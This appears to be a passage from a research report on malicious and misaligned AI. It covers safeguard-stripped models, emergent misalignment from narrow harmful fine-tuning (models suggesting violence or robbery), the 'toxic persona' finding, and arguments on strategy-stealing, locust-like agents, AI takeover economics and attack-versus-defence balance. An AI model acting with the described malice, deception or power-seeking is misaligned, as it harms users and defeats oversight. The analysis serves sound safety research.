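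The stripped Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when the task required them to criticise their own decisions. But the stripped Gemma model reported slightly less confidence than the original, while the stripped Qwen model reported more. Both followed instructions nearly as well as the originals, although the stripped Gemma model was less specific about what would change its decision.

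Fafuła has good evidence that the models became more optimistic as a side effect, but not that they became less capable. None of the models could predict share prices, so the task could not reveal a loss of skill, and two model families are too few to establish a general rule. A fraudster who wants a persuasive email would hardly notice a little extra optimism. Someone who leaves an agent to run an attack for several days has more reason to care, because an agent that overrates its chances may take risks that get its operator caught.

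These results do not show whether stripping or weak hardware held back the models in Taiwan. On present evidence, stripping causes a real loss in some cases but only a small one in others, so it is a poor safeguard for defenders to rely on.

### Harmful training that spreads

Stripping a model's safeguards makes it willing to help with harm. Other kinds of training make it harmful even when no one asks for harm, and their effects are much less precise. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The finding, known as emergent misalignment, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

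In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it was not limited to code. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on good advice about the same subjects made no such suggestions.

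Changing one part of the model's behaviour altered much of the rest, which seems to contradict the idea of a separable layer. But it was mostly bad conduct that spread, and the model could still hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent. A model's good habits may therefore be tied much more closely to one another than to its skill.

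Whether a model refuses requests seems to be separate from whether it is malicious. Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It resembles a stripped model, though OpenAI made it differently. It misbehaved in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general malice until the researchers trained it on bad advice. It then became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

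Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Misbehaviour rose in most of the models, but no model's average refusal rate changed by more than about six percentage points. A model can therefore become malicious while still refusing about as often as before, just as it can lose its refusals without becoming malicious.

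Domingues and colleagues measured susceptibility as the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% has a Δ of 0.5. Average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The Qwen model's unusual architecture may explain its low score, since the training method may have reached only part of the network. The rise was smallest for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

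The harmful training also reduced average coherence in all eight models, though barely in two of them. Ministral-3-14B and one other model lost more than five percentage points on tests of ability. Ministral was also the model most susceptible to the training, so some of its apparent malice may have been incompetence.

Researchers still disagree about why the harm spreads. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including villains, from its pre-training text. In their account, training on bad car advice strengthens the sort of character who would give it, along with that character's other vices. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment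 with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in open-weight models to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the whole model turns into an evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and harmful training data, the altered model's answers tended to be more malicious when the question was closer to the training data, as represented inside the original model. The average correlation between this distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Rewriting content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved the effect. On this account, harmful training works as other training does, affecting answers to similar questions strongly and answers to distant ones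 weakly. This fits the uneven results of Domingues and colleagues better than a complete change of character would.

Emergent misalignment may be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it with about 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, recovery that looked almost instant came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers corrected for this, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Either way, such retraining only helps someone who has the model's weights and wants it to behave well.

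### The malicious builder's own alignment problem

A model that has become broadly harmful is poorly suited to helping criminals. Many of the altered models gave harmful advice to their own users, whereas a fraudster wants a system that deceives the victims but gives the fraudster accurate information. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. An owner who uses such a model to report on a break-in cannot rely on those reports.

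Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung generalize this to systems more capable than people, and argue that a malicious developer faces the same technical problem as a well-meaning one. They define an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not those wishes are good. Someone who plans to seize power with an AI system needs it to carry out a long series of steps reliably. If the system has its own aims, the plan fails, and the system may become as dangerous to its owner as to everyone else.

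This offers only limited comfort, because alignment comes in degrees, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act. A cult that wants to cause one disaster needs a system to obey only once, while a dictator needs it to keep obeying for years, even as the dictator's wishes change. The obstacle is therefore smaller for crude plans than for ambitious ones.

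A malicious builder can also use the methods developed to align well-intentioned systems. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes these methods as "purpose-agnostic tools", which a government could use to make a model censor as readily as a company uses them to make it polite. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that Anthropic's researchers said they thought one of their training methods would also make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Someone who strips the safeguards from an existing model has even less to do, because the original developer has already taught it to follow instructions. Fafuła's stripped models still produced every answer in the required form.

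So the alignment problem is mostly a nuisance for today's criminals. The agents in Taiwan skipped one target but still helped break into others. The problem should matter more to anyone who trains a system to pursue harm, or gives one great power and little supervision.

If obedient AI is what malicious builders lack, better alignment might help them more than it protects everyone else. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for cases where powerful AI is aligned to malicious people. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe overall.

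Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that Yum should compare a world with better alignment to one in which AI advances without it. Yum counts surveillance and cyberattacks among the harms of aligned AI, but many such uses will become possible whether or not anyone solves alignment. Yum also leaves out the worst harm that alignment is meant to prevent, a powerful system escaping human control, and draws examples of misalignment from comic failures such as mistranslated names.

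Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison, but its result may differ between models. A developer who makes a closed model more obedient can still decide whom it obeys, but if the model is open-weight, everyone who downloads it also gets the added obedience and can remove the refusals.

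## Judging whether good aims are a handicap in competition

If better alignment gives everyone obedient AI, well-intentioned and malicious people could have equally capable systems. The well-intentioned side might still lose because it refuses to use some effective tactics. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this handicap is smaller than it looks. His argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that good agents can match whatever harmful ones do to gain influence.

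Christiano was thinking of misaligned AI, not AI that someone had made harmful on purpose. His reasoning applies fairly well to malicious AI whose goal is money or power, but much less well to malicious AI whose main goal is destruction.

### The argument from symmetry

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In a two-player game where both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The argument requires only that the strategy be available to both sides, not that one player watch and copy the other.

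Christiano imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and hostile AI controls 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the hostile AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the hostile AI, all 100 parties should end up with equal shares on average, leaving humans with 99%. The hostile AI may have a fixed goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, while people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano therefore asks only that people can match its "flexible" influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide.

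Jessica Taylor had already proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In these games, each player chooses an action, and the rules, which treat all players alike, divide a fixed prize among them. The division may also depend on a fact that nobody knows. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows how its rivals choose their actions. It can then secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is.

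The proof works by splitting the coalition. For example, suppose three allied prospectors and one hostile one each choose a valley to search for gold. The hostile prospector has a 70% chance of picking the north valley and a 30% chance of picking the south. If each ally picks independently with the same odds, nothing distinguishes the four prospectors, so each can expect a quarter of the gold, and the allies can expect three quarters between them, wherever the gold is. With k = 100, the same reasoning gives Christiano's 99%.

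A majority can sometimes do much better than this. Taylor describes a game in which the prize goes to everyone who picks the most popular of many options. A majority can secretly agree on one at random, leaving everyone else to guess. But readers of Taylor's post showed that a narrow majority can also do worse than its size suggests. In one example, five players start with 20% of the prize each and choose red or blue. Each player in the larger group then pays 10 percentage points to each player in the smaller group. Two allies who choose different colours always finish with at least half the prize between them, so the other three, who are 60% of the players, get at most half.

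The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice. A coalition has to know its rival's strategy, which a hostile group will try to hide. The best action also depends on circumstances such as location, and Taylor admits that it is not obvious how to adapt one agent's plan to another's situation. Spying is less of a problem, even though a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, because the proof only requires each part of the coalition to coordinate as well as the rival does.

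Christiano's case for the assumption in the real world is less formal. An aligned AI can make money the same way a hostile one does, only for a different bank account, and the same is true of most ways of gathering resources. A majority can also stop the minority from doing something harmful instead of matching it, an option the theorem ignores. Christiano concluded that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to serve as a starting point, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Some readers thought the list was a good reason to abandon the assumption.

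### How the 99% can shrink

Some of these failures are easy to put into numbers.

| What happens when people start with 99% | People's expected share |
|---|---|
| Both sides gain influence equally well | 99% |
| People invest a tenth of their resources and the hostile AI invests everything | about 91% |
| The hostile AI has a 20% chance of destroying everything | 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79% |
| The hostile AI extorts an even split by threatening to destroy everything | 50% |

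The 91% reflects people's desire to live well now, while a hostile AI might save everything for the future. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly reverse by taxing savers.

The chance of destruction is a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes a prize of fixed size. Splitting into 99 groups does not help, since no group wants to copy a strategy that destroys everything. The 79% is an average over two outcomes, an 80% chance that people keep almost everything and a 20% chance that they lose it all. An agent that wanted destruction would therefore have a 20% chance of achieving it with only 1% of the resources.

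Christiano did not know how serious the threat of extortion was. A majority cannot use extortion itself, because it cares about the world it would be threatening to destroy. It might refuse to give in, but then it has to hope the threat was a bluff.

### Advantages that a harmful agent might have

Christiano thought the assumption was most likely to fail because making AI safe takes extra work. If developers can build capable AI but find it hard to make it pursue what people want, careful developers have to do work that careless ones skip. Malicious builders need obedient systems too, but they can avoid most of this work by removing the safeguards from a model that someone else has aligned.

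In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposed that developers had solved alignment and asked whether good values would still be a disadvantage in themselves. One possible reason is that good agents accept moral limits, so a rival that is willing to lie, cheat and steal has more options. The most effective strategy might also involve tyranny or a great deal of suffering, and a good agent that used it would be sacrificing what it was competing for. The success of free societies is some comfort, but Carlsmith points out that a hundred years of evidence covers only a few of the possible political systems.

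Models' moral limits can also handicap the malicious side, as the operator in Taiwan found when the better models refused to help. The defenders' advantage here depends on developers keeping control of the best models, or on those models having limits that are hard to remove.

People are also physically vulnerable, and a good agent has to protect them. A hostile AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they need complex infrastructure. Most malicious AI today also has a human owner who could catch the plague, and that risk would deter a fraudster but not a doomsday cult.

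Persuasion creates a subtler weakness, because an enemy can turn an AI that does whatever its owner wants by manipulating the owner. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that. A simple ideology might also win converts faster than a complicated set of values, and people with complicated values could not copy that advantage without giving up those values. Christiano thought this imbalance in persuasion mattered more than physical vulnerability because it could cause trouble before AI became very powerful.

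Recklessness can also be an advantage, because an agent that does not care whether the world survives can use dangerous technologies that a cautious one would leave alone. Carlsmith adds that an agent may gain ground by failing to reflect, even when reflection would have shown it that it was making a mistake by its own standards. Christiano was not very worried about recklessness, arguing that it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. People who want to kill everyone are rarer than reckless people, but Christiano did not think they were rare enough to change this conclusion. The argument plays down accidents only because it treats malice as the greater threat.

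All of these advantages depend on who the rival is. Carlsmith concedes that it is slightly unfair to test good values against every conceivable rival. A bad agent might also have scruples, or vulnerable people to protect. The strategy-stealing assumption could be roughly true of the rivals people actually meet, even though it almost certainly doesn't hold against every possible agent.

### Wei Dai's objections

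Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, had suggested some of the failures on Christiano's list and raised others after reading it. Wei Dai's main objection is that a safe AI defers to the people it serves, whose wishes are often short-term and sometimes mistaken, while a hostile AI can use all its ability to plan for the distant future. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program is gaining better positions, but the only way to match it is to let another program that plays to win choose every move. On this view, people have to choose between an AI that defers to them and one that can compete.

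Christiano replied that what people want, properly understood, includes staying in control and gaining resources to use later. If they expect a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, an AI that serves them well will start gathering the same kind. Wei Dai answered that people might accept this in general and still have no way to act on it without giving up control. Christiano did not have time to continue, and they did not reach agreement.

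Wei Dai's objection seems right where the hostile AI is much more intelligent than the people it opposes and answers to nobody. It is weaker for the malicious systems now in use, because their owners slow them down too. A criminal who wants to stay in control also has to choose between obedience and speed. The operator in Taiwan, for example, could barely keep up with what 12 agents were producing.

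Another objection is that people might be unable to copy a hostile AI's plan because they cannot observe or understand it. Christiano answers that a good AI can manage without seeing the plan if it searches for plans as well as the hostile AI does. This is convincing for making money but not for a surprise attack, because a defender may know how to launch such an attack without knowing that one is coming. Another reader illustrated this with a duel between two equally fast gunmen, in which the one who shoots first leaves the other no chance to copy.

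Wei Dai also pointed out that some people want to end all human life, for example to stop suffering, and could build AI systems with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. This concession matters most for malicious AI because it concerns someone who builds a harmful system on purpose, and a strategy that nobody else would want to copy.

### Rivals who cannot be bargained with

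Carlsmith argues that people often confuse two kinds of destructive competition. In an arms race, each country builds weapons because the other does, although both would rather spend the money on something else. In a race to colonise space, every party might use up huge amounts of resources to get ahead, although all would prefer to go slower. Everyone in these races would gain from an agreement to stop. The parties may not trust one another enough to make one, but Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make binding promises easier.

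No such agreement is possible with a rival that values the race for its own sake. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", a system that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let a traveller reach the next one 1% faster. Even a system obsessed with paperclips would refuse, because it needs the galaxy's matter for paperclips, and it would gladly sign a treaty against such waste. A locust would burn the galaxy, and it would also enjoy building weapons, so nobody could offer it anything in return for disarming. Restraint makes sense when it encourages restraint in others, but a locust would only exploit it.

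Locusts are an extreme case, and a listener at the talk pointed out that the first ones would probably be only "half-locusts". Carlsmith replied that competition would still push towards full locusts. A system that comes to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge over the rest, and continued competition would then favour systems that valued growth even more.

An agent that values harm is just as hard to bargain with, but it does not have the same competitive advantage. Carlsmith notes that sadists are not necessarily competitive. Cruelty takes time and resources that a rival could spend on growing, so well-intentioned agents have a reasonable chance of outgrowing a sadist. They may still not be safe from it, because a sadist can do great damage without winning the competition.

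In a comment on the talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was less worried about locusts. Greenblatt put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at "perhaps like 80%", and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Greenblatt reasoned that distances in space are enormous, so whoever reaches a resource first can protect it by devoting a small part of it to defence, unless an attacker is willing to commit far more. Greenblatt had some doubt about this because the most efficient large structures might be easy targets.

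The estimate covers only attempts to take resources. Greenblatt separately estimated a roughly 40% chance that some agent could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the physical state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Both figures are guesses about technology that does not exist, but the distinction between taking and destroying also matters on Earth, where the balance between attack and defence varies by domain. Defences that can stop an attacker from seizing territory may still fail against one who only wants to destroy it.

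### When a selfish system prefers to trade

Competition can restrain harmful agents as well as threaten good ones. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson applies economic theories about bandits and dictators to an AI far more capable than people. Thompson assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

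Stealing zinc is cheaper than buying it, so an AI that does not care about the sellers will steal unless it expects people to punish the theft. The threat of punishment is credible only if punishing the AI would leave people better off than putting up with the theft. If the threat is credible and the penalty is harsh enough, the AI will buy the zinc.

Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, to which people can move. It no longer trades in this version, but it may take only part of what people have so that they do not leave. Let S be what it gains by stealing everything at once, T what it gains in each period by taking a moderate amount, and s what it gains in each later period if it has driven people away. Its patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. The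 AI holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the future income the AI loses by stealing everything, and the right side is the extra amount it gains today. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI holds back when δ is at least 0.5.

The same condition applies when there is only one AI and people cannot escape. People who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing, so a patient AI taxes them rather than taking everything, as a sensible dictator would. Thompson expects a digital system to be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

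In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, because the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor escape from it.

Thompson argues that even an AI that is better than people at everything would leave mining to them, because it has more valuable uses for its time. This is a useful reply to the idea that power without kindness must end in catastrophe, but it assumes that people produce something worth having. People also occupy land and use energy. If human labour becomes "wildly uncompetitive" in the long run, as Carlsmith expects, a selfish AI might gain more from clearing the land than from taxing the people who live on it.

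The model also weakens quickly if the AI is malicious. Thompson's AI is indifferent to people, so it ruins them only when that pays. Suppose that it also gains an amount m in every period in which it ruins people instead of taxing them. The condition for holding back becomes

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T + m

With the same figures as before and an m of 3, the AI needs a patience of at least 0.875. Once m reaches 4, no amount of patience is enough. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would avoid gratuitous cruelty, because torture reduces their output, but this doesn't protect them from an owner who values the torture more than the output.

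Refusing to produce fails for a similar reason. A system that wants people to suffer already has part of what it wants if they are living in poverty. Punishment can still work if the system has something to lose, or if the punishment stops it from doing more harm. Escape works best, since people who have left are out of its reach. Thompson's model therefore fits most of the criminals described earlier, who want money and want to avoid prison, much better than it fits someone whose goal is destruction.

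Rival AIs may still help against an AI bent on destruction, though not by changing its incentives. A selfish AI that profits from human output has good reason to stop another AI from destroying its source of income.

### AI systems that police one another

The science fiction author David Brin wants to build this kind of rivalry into society. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argued that AI systems should hold one another accountable, because people will soon be too slow to notice when an AI is cheating. Each system would need a separate identity. A system that helped stop harm by reporting wrongdoing could earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Systems would have a particular incentive to report any that refused to identify themselves, and people would still have a say in what counted as wrongdoing.

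Brin does not expect unregulated competition to achieve this. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* (2023), he agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees, and takes markets, democracy, science, courts and sport as models. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Brin wanted every AI agent to have a unique digital licence, and "white hat" AI to fight the bad actors on people's behalf.

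The case for the plan rests on human history. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin calls competition of this kind "the only method that ever tamed human predators". This understates the role of force, since rival lawyers can expose a crime but rely on the police to arrest the criminal. People are also much more equal in ability than AI systems may be, and they cannot copy themselves. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin asks for a diversity of designs and minds. This is sensible, because a thousand copies of one model would probably miss the same things.

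Separate identities are not enough to make systems inform on one another if the systems share an owner. The 12 agents in Taiwan had different roles, but they all worked for the same person and had no reason to inform on one another. They would be useful informants only if they had something to gain from a different authority, and their owner would presumably try to prevent that.

Rewards for good behaviour would not win over a system that values harm, but the plan can still work as long as other systems notice what it is doing. Licensing would help because websites and banks could turn away unlicensed agents, but it would not expose a system that stayed on a private machine until it was ready to attack. A malicious system might also obtain a licence and make false accusations, to get honest systems shut down or to collect the rewards and become more powerful.

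WIRED's version of the plan should therefore work best against swindlers and others who have to keep operating in public, because each new victim is another chance to detect them. It protects much less against a system that needs to succeed only once.

### The dangers of preventing competition

When neither bargaining nor rivalry can restrain an agent, people can try to stop anyone from creating it, or at least keep it from growing strong. Carlsmith considers bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on space colonisation, population growth, technological progress and military power. The same measures might apply to sadistic agents, or to technologies that could let a single person destroy everything. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

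An authority that controlled competition might not even work. It would have to foresee new threats, settle conflicts within its own ranks, and keep its values from drifting while still allowing people to learn and change their minds. The pressures it was trying to suppress could reappear inside it, since officials who valued power for its own sake might rise faster than others.

Carlsmith warns that such an authority may not be the wise one its supporters usually imagine. It could turn out to be a totalitarian state, or a milder but incompetent monopoly that kept out newcomers and stopped experimentation, and in either case the controls would destroy much of what they were supposed to protect.

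Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how bad uncontrolled competition would be. A locust would still have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, a universe of locusts would still contain conscious experience. An audience member suggested that competition often rewards goodness, because businesses succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money, and would serve cruel or unconscious buyers just as efficiently if those buyers were rich.

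Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves locust-like values. Another listener said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they place targeted limits on capitalism. Carlsmith largely accepted the comparison and said the true answer may be a dull one, the right mix of control from above and freedom from below.

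The principle is easier to accept for AI built to do harm, because hardly anyone would defend the freedom to create it, but it is no easier to enforce. A malicious system can run unseen on private computers, so an authority could be sure of finding it only by inspecting what everyone runs. Anyone who took over that authority could disable the AI systems that well-intentioned people rely on for defence.

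## Judging when attack beats defence

An authority that inspected every private computer would be hard to justify if well-intentioned people could outmatch any malicious system. Whether they can depends partly on which side has the better AI, and partly on how hard each side's task is. A burglar needs only one unlocked window, while the householder has to check them all. When the attacker's task is that much easier, a fairly weak system can do great damage to people who have a much stronger one.

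### The claim that good AI will defeat bad AI

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at a new company, AMI Labs, is the best-known proponent of the optimistic view. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he said developers can either keep AI secret and hope that people with bad intentions never get it, or release it as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and those people "always trail behind". He preferred the second strategy. He argued that if someone builds a badly behaved system, by accident or deliberately, smarter and better-behaved systems will take it down, as police or armies would.

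The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. This is true but not very reassuring, because police often arrive after a shooting, and arresting the shooter is enough only if society can bear the harm already done.

In a longer conversation the same year, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun added that progress in AI would be gradual and spread over many groups, so no system would get far ahead of the others, and that whenever someone made an advance, someone else would find a countermeasure. Fridman brought up nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who had them first, and LeCun replied that AI would not arrive in a single breakthrough. His reply addresses the fear of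 a sudden lead, but gradual progress does not guarantee an effective defence. Eighty years after nuclear weapons were invented, the states that own them still rely on the threat of retaliation, because nobody can reliably shoot down a large missile attack.

LeCun has not become more worried since. In October 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026).

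The argument holds only if well-intentioned people have more and better AI than their enemies, and if better AI is enough to stop worse AI. The first condition is roughly true today, although criminals sometimes steal access to the best models, and the autonomous attack system that Google found in November also used frontier models. The second is true only in some domains.

### Why a weaker system may be enough

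A more capable AI helps a defender only if more capability can solve the defender's problem. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that makes predictions about proteins. Someone might develop a toxic agent with a fairly weak model, while even a very capable model might not easily find a cure, because harming a body is a different and often easier problem than healing it.

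The same paper points out that a lead matters little once performance in a field approaches a ceiling. No computer can beat a child who plays noughts and crosses without mistakes. When both sides are near the ceiling, the result depends on whether the ability favours attack or defence.

Nick Bostrom built a more general argument on this kind of asymmetry in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which he circulated in 2018. The paper compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes", a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from everyday materials. Real nuclear weapons are so hard to build because of physics, not because of a wise decision.

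The hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no effective global governance, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction on purpose. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

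The vulnerable world hypothesis directly contradicts LeCun's strategy. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home, giving one to every decent person would not protect a city from the first person who wanted to destroy it. But the hypothesis only concerns what would happen if such a technology existed, and does not establish that AI is one or will lead to one. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warned about the dangers of relying too much on governance to prevent it. His doubt is a reasonable answer to a claim about the general trend, but it is less useful for judging a particular technology, because a single technology that made mass destruction easy would be enough.

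### The arithmetic of many attackers

Bostrom's argument gets much of its force from the number of people who might try. Suppose that N people each attempt a catastrophic attack in a given year and each has a probability p of success. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 attackers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A catastrophe can therefore be likely even when each attacker will almost certainly fail.

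| Attackers | Each attacker's chance in a year | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000, because defences block nine in ten | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000, because defences block 99 in 100 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

Defences that block nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks therefore make a large difference, but a tenfold rise in the number of attackers cancels it. Even if the number of attackers stays the same, at 10% a year the chance of at least one success within ten years is back to 63%, so defences that stop improving only postpone the disaster.

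AI could increase both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect that one motivated person with AI might accomplish what used to take a team of experts. That would make existing attackers more likely to succeed and add people who would never have found a team.

The calculation depends heavily on attackers succeeding or failing independently, which is doubtful when many of them use the same few models. Suppose that in one year out of ten, a new method gives each of the 1,000 attackers a one-in-100 chance, and that they have no chance in the other nine. Each attacker's average chance is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one success in a given year drops from 63% to about 10%. The average number of successes stays at one a year, because about ten attacks succeed in the bad year. Shared tools therefore concentrate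 successful attacks in fewer years, which is worse for a society that could recover from one attack but not from ten at once.

The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts and the chance of success stay constant. But arrests may discourage others, a publicised success may inspire imitators, and both sides learn from failure. Nobody knows how many people would seriously attempt mass murder with the help of AI, or how likely they would be to succeed. The 63% figure illustrates how small chances add up, and anyone who uses it as a forecast needs evidence for both inputs.

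How much it matters whether attack beats defence depends on the harm one successful attack can do. Banks withstand thousands of successful frauds, so the average loss is a useful measure for them. If defences block nine in ten frauds of similar size, they prevent about nine tenths of the harm. For engineered pandemics, the important measure is the chance that even one attack succeeds.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

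AI will probably increase the effort that goes into both attack and defence, since it makes both attackers and defenders more productive. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that growth on both sides can shift the balance between them, although people often expect the balance to stay the same.

Earlier writers on military strategy had treated the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. But this implies that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, and there is no reason why it should be. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the ratio vary with the amount the defender spends:

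R = D / A

Here D is the amount the defender invests, and A is the least the attacker must invest to expect a given degree of success. A larger R means an easier attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. Suppose $2 million pays for half the wall. An invader can walk round the end for, say, $100,000, so R, the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, is 20. Another $2 million completes the wall, and the invader now needs $8 million to break through, so R falls to 0.5. The defender has doubled its spending and made the attack 80 times as expensive. France's Maginot Line resembled the half-built wall because it did not cover the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the German invasion of 1940 would have been noticeably harder if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

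"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" describes the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. When both sides increase their investment from a low level, the attacker benefits more, because it gets better at finding gaps in the defence. Beyond a certain level, further investment by both sides favours the defender, who has fewer gaps left to close.

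Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability x, and the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability x(1 − x). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
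|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The two sides are equally good in every row, and the rows differ only in how thoroughly both sides search. Better AI on both sides first makes the program much less safe and later much safer.

This pattern is encouraging for defenders in the long run, provided they can close the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe think its conditions are unlikely to hold for missile defence but may hold for defence against drone swarms. Software complicates the pattern too, because programmers keep adding code with new flaws, and a repair does not protect users until it reaches their computers.

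Defenders will not all become safe at the same time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) distinguishes the richest technology firms, some of which already invest in AI for defence, from "trailing-edge organizations". Some of the firms' spending also protects their customers, such as owners of Apple devices. But organisations often run their own software too, which nobody else will repair. The same AI could therefore make a small hospital less safe while making a large cloud provider safer.

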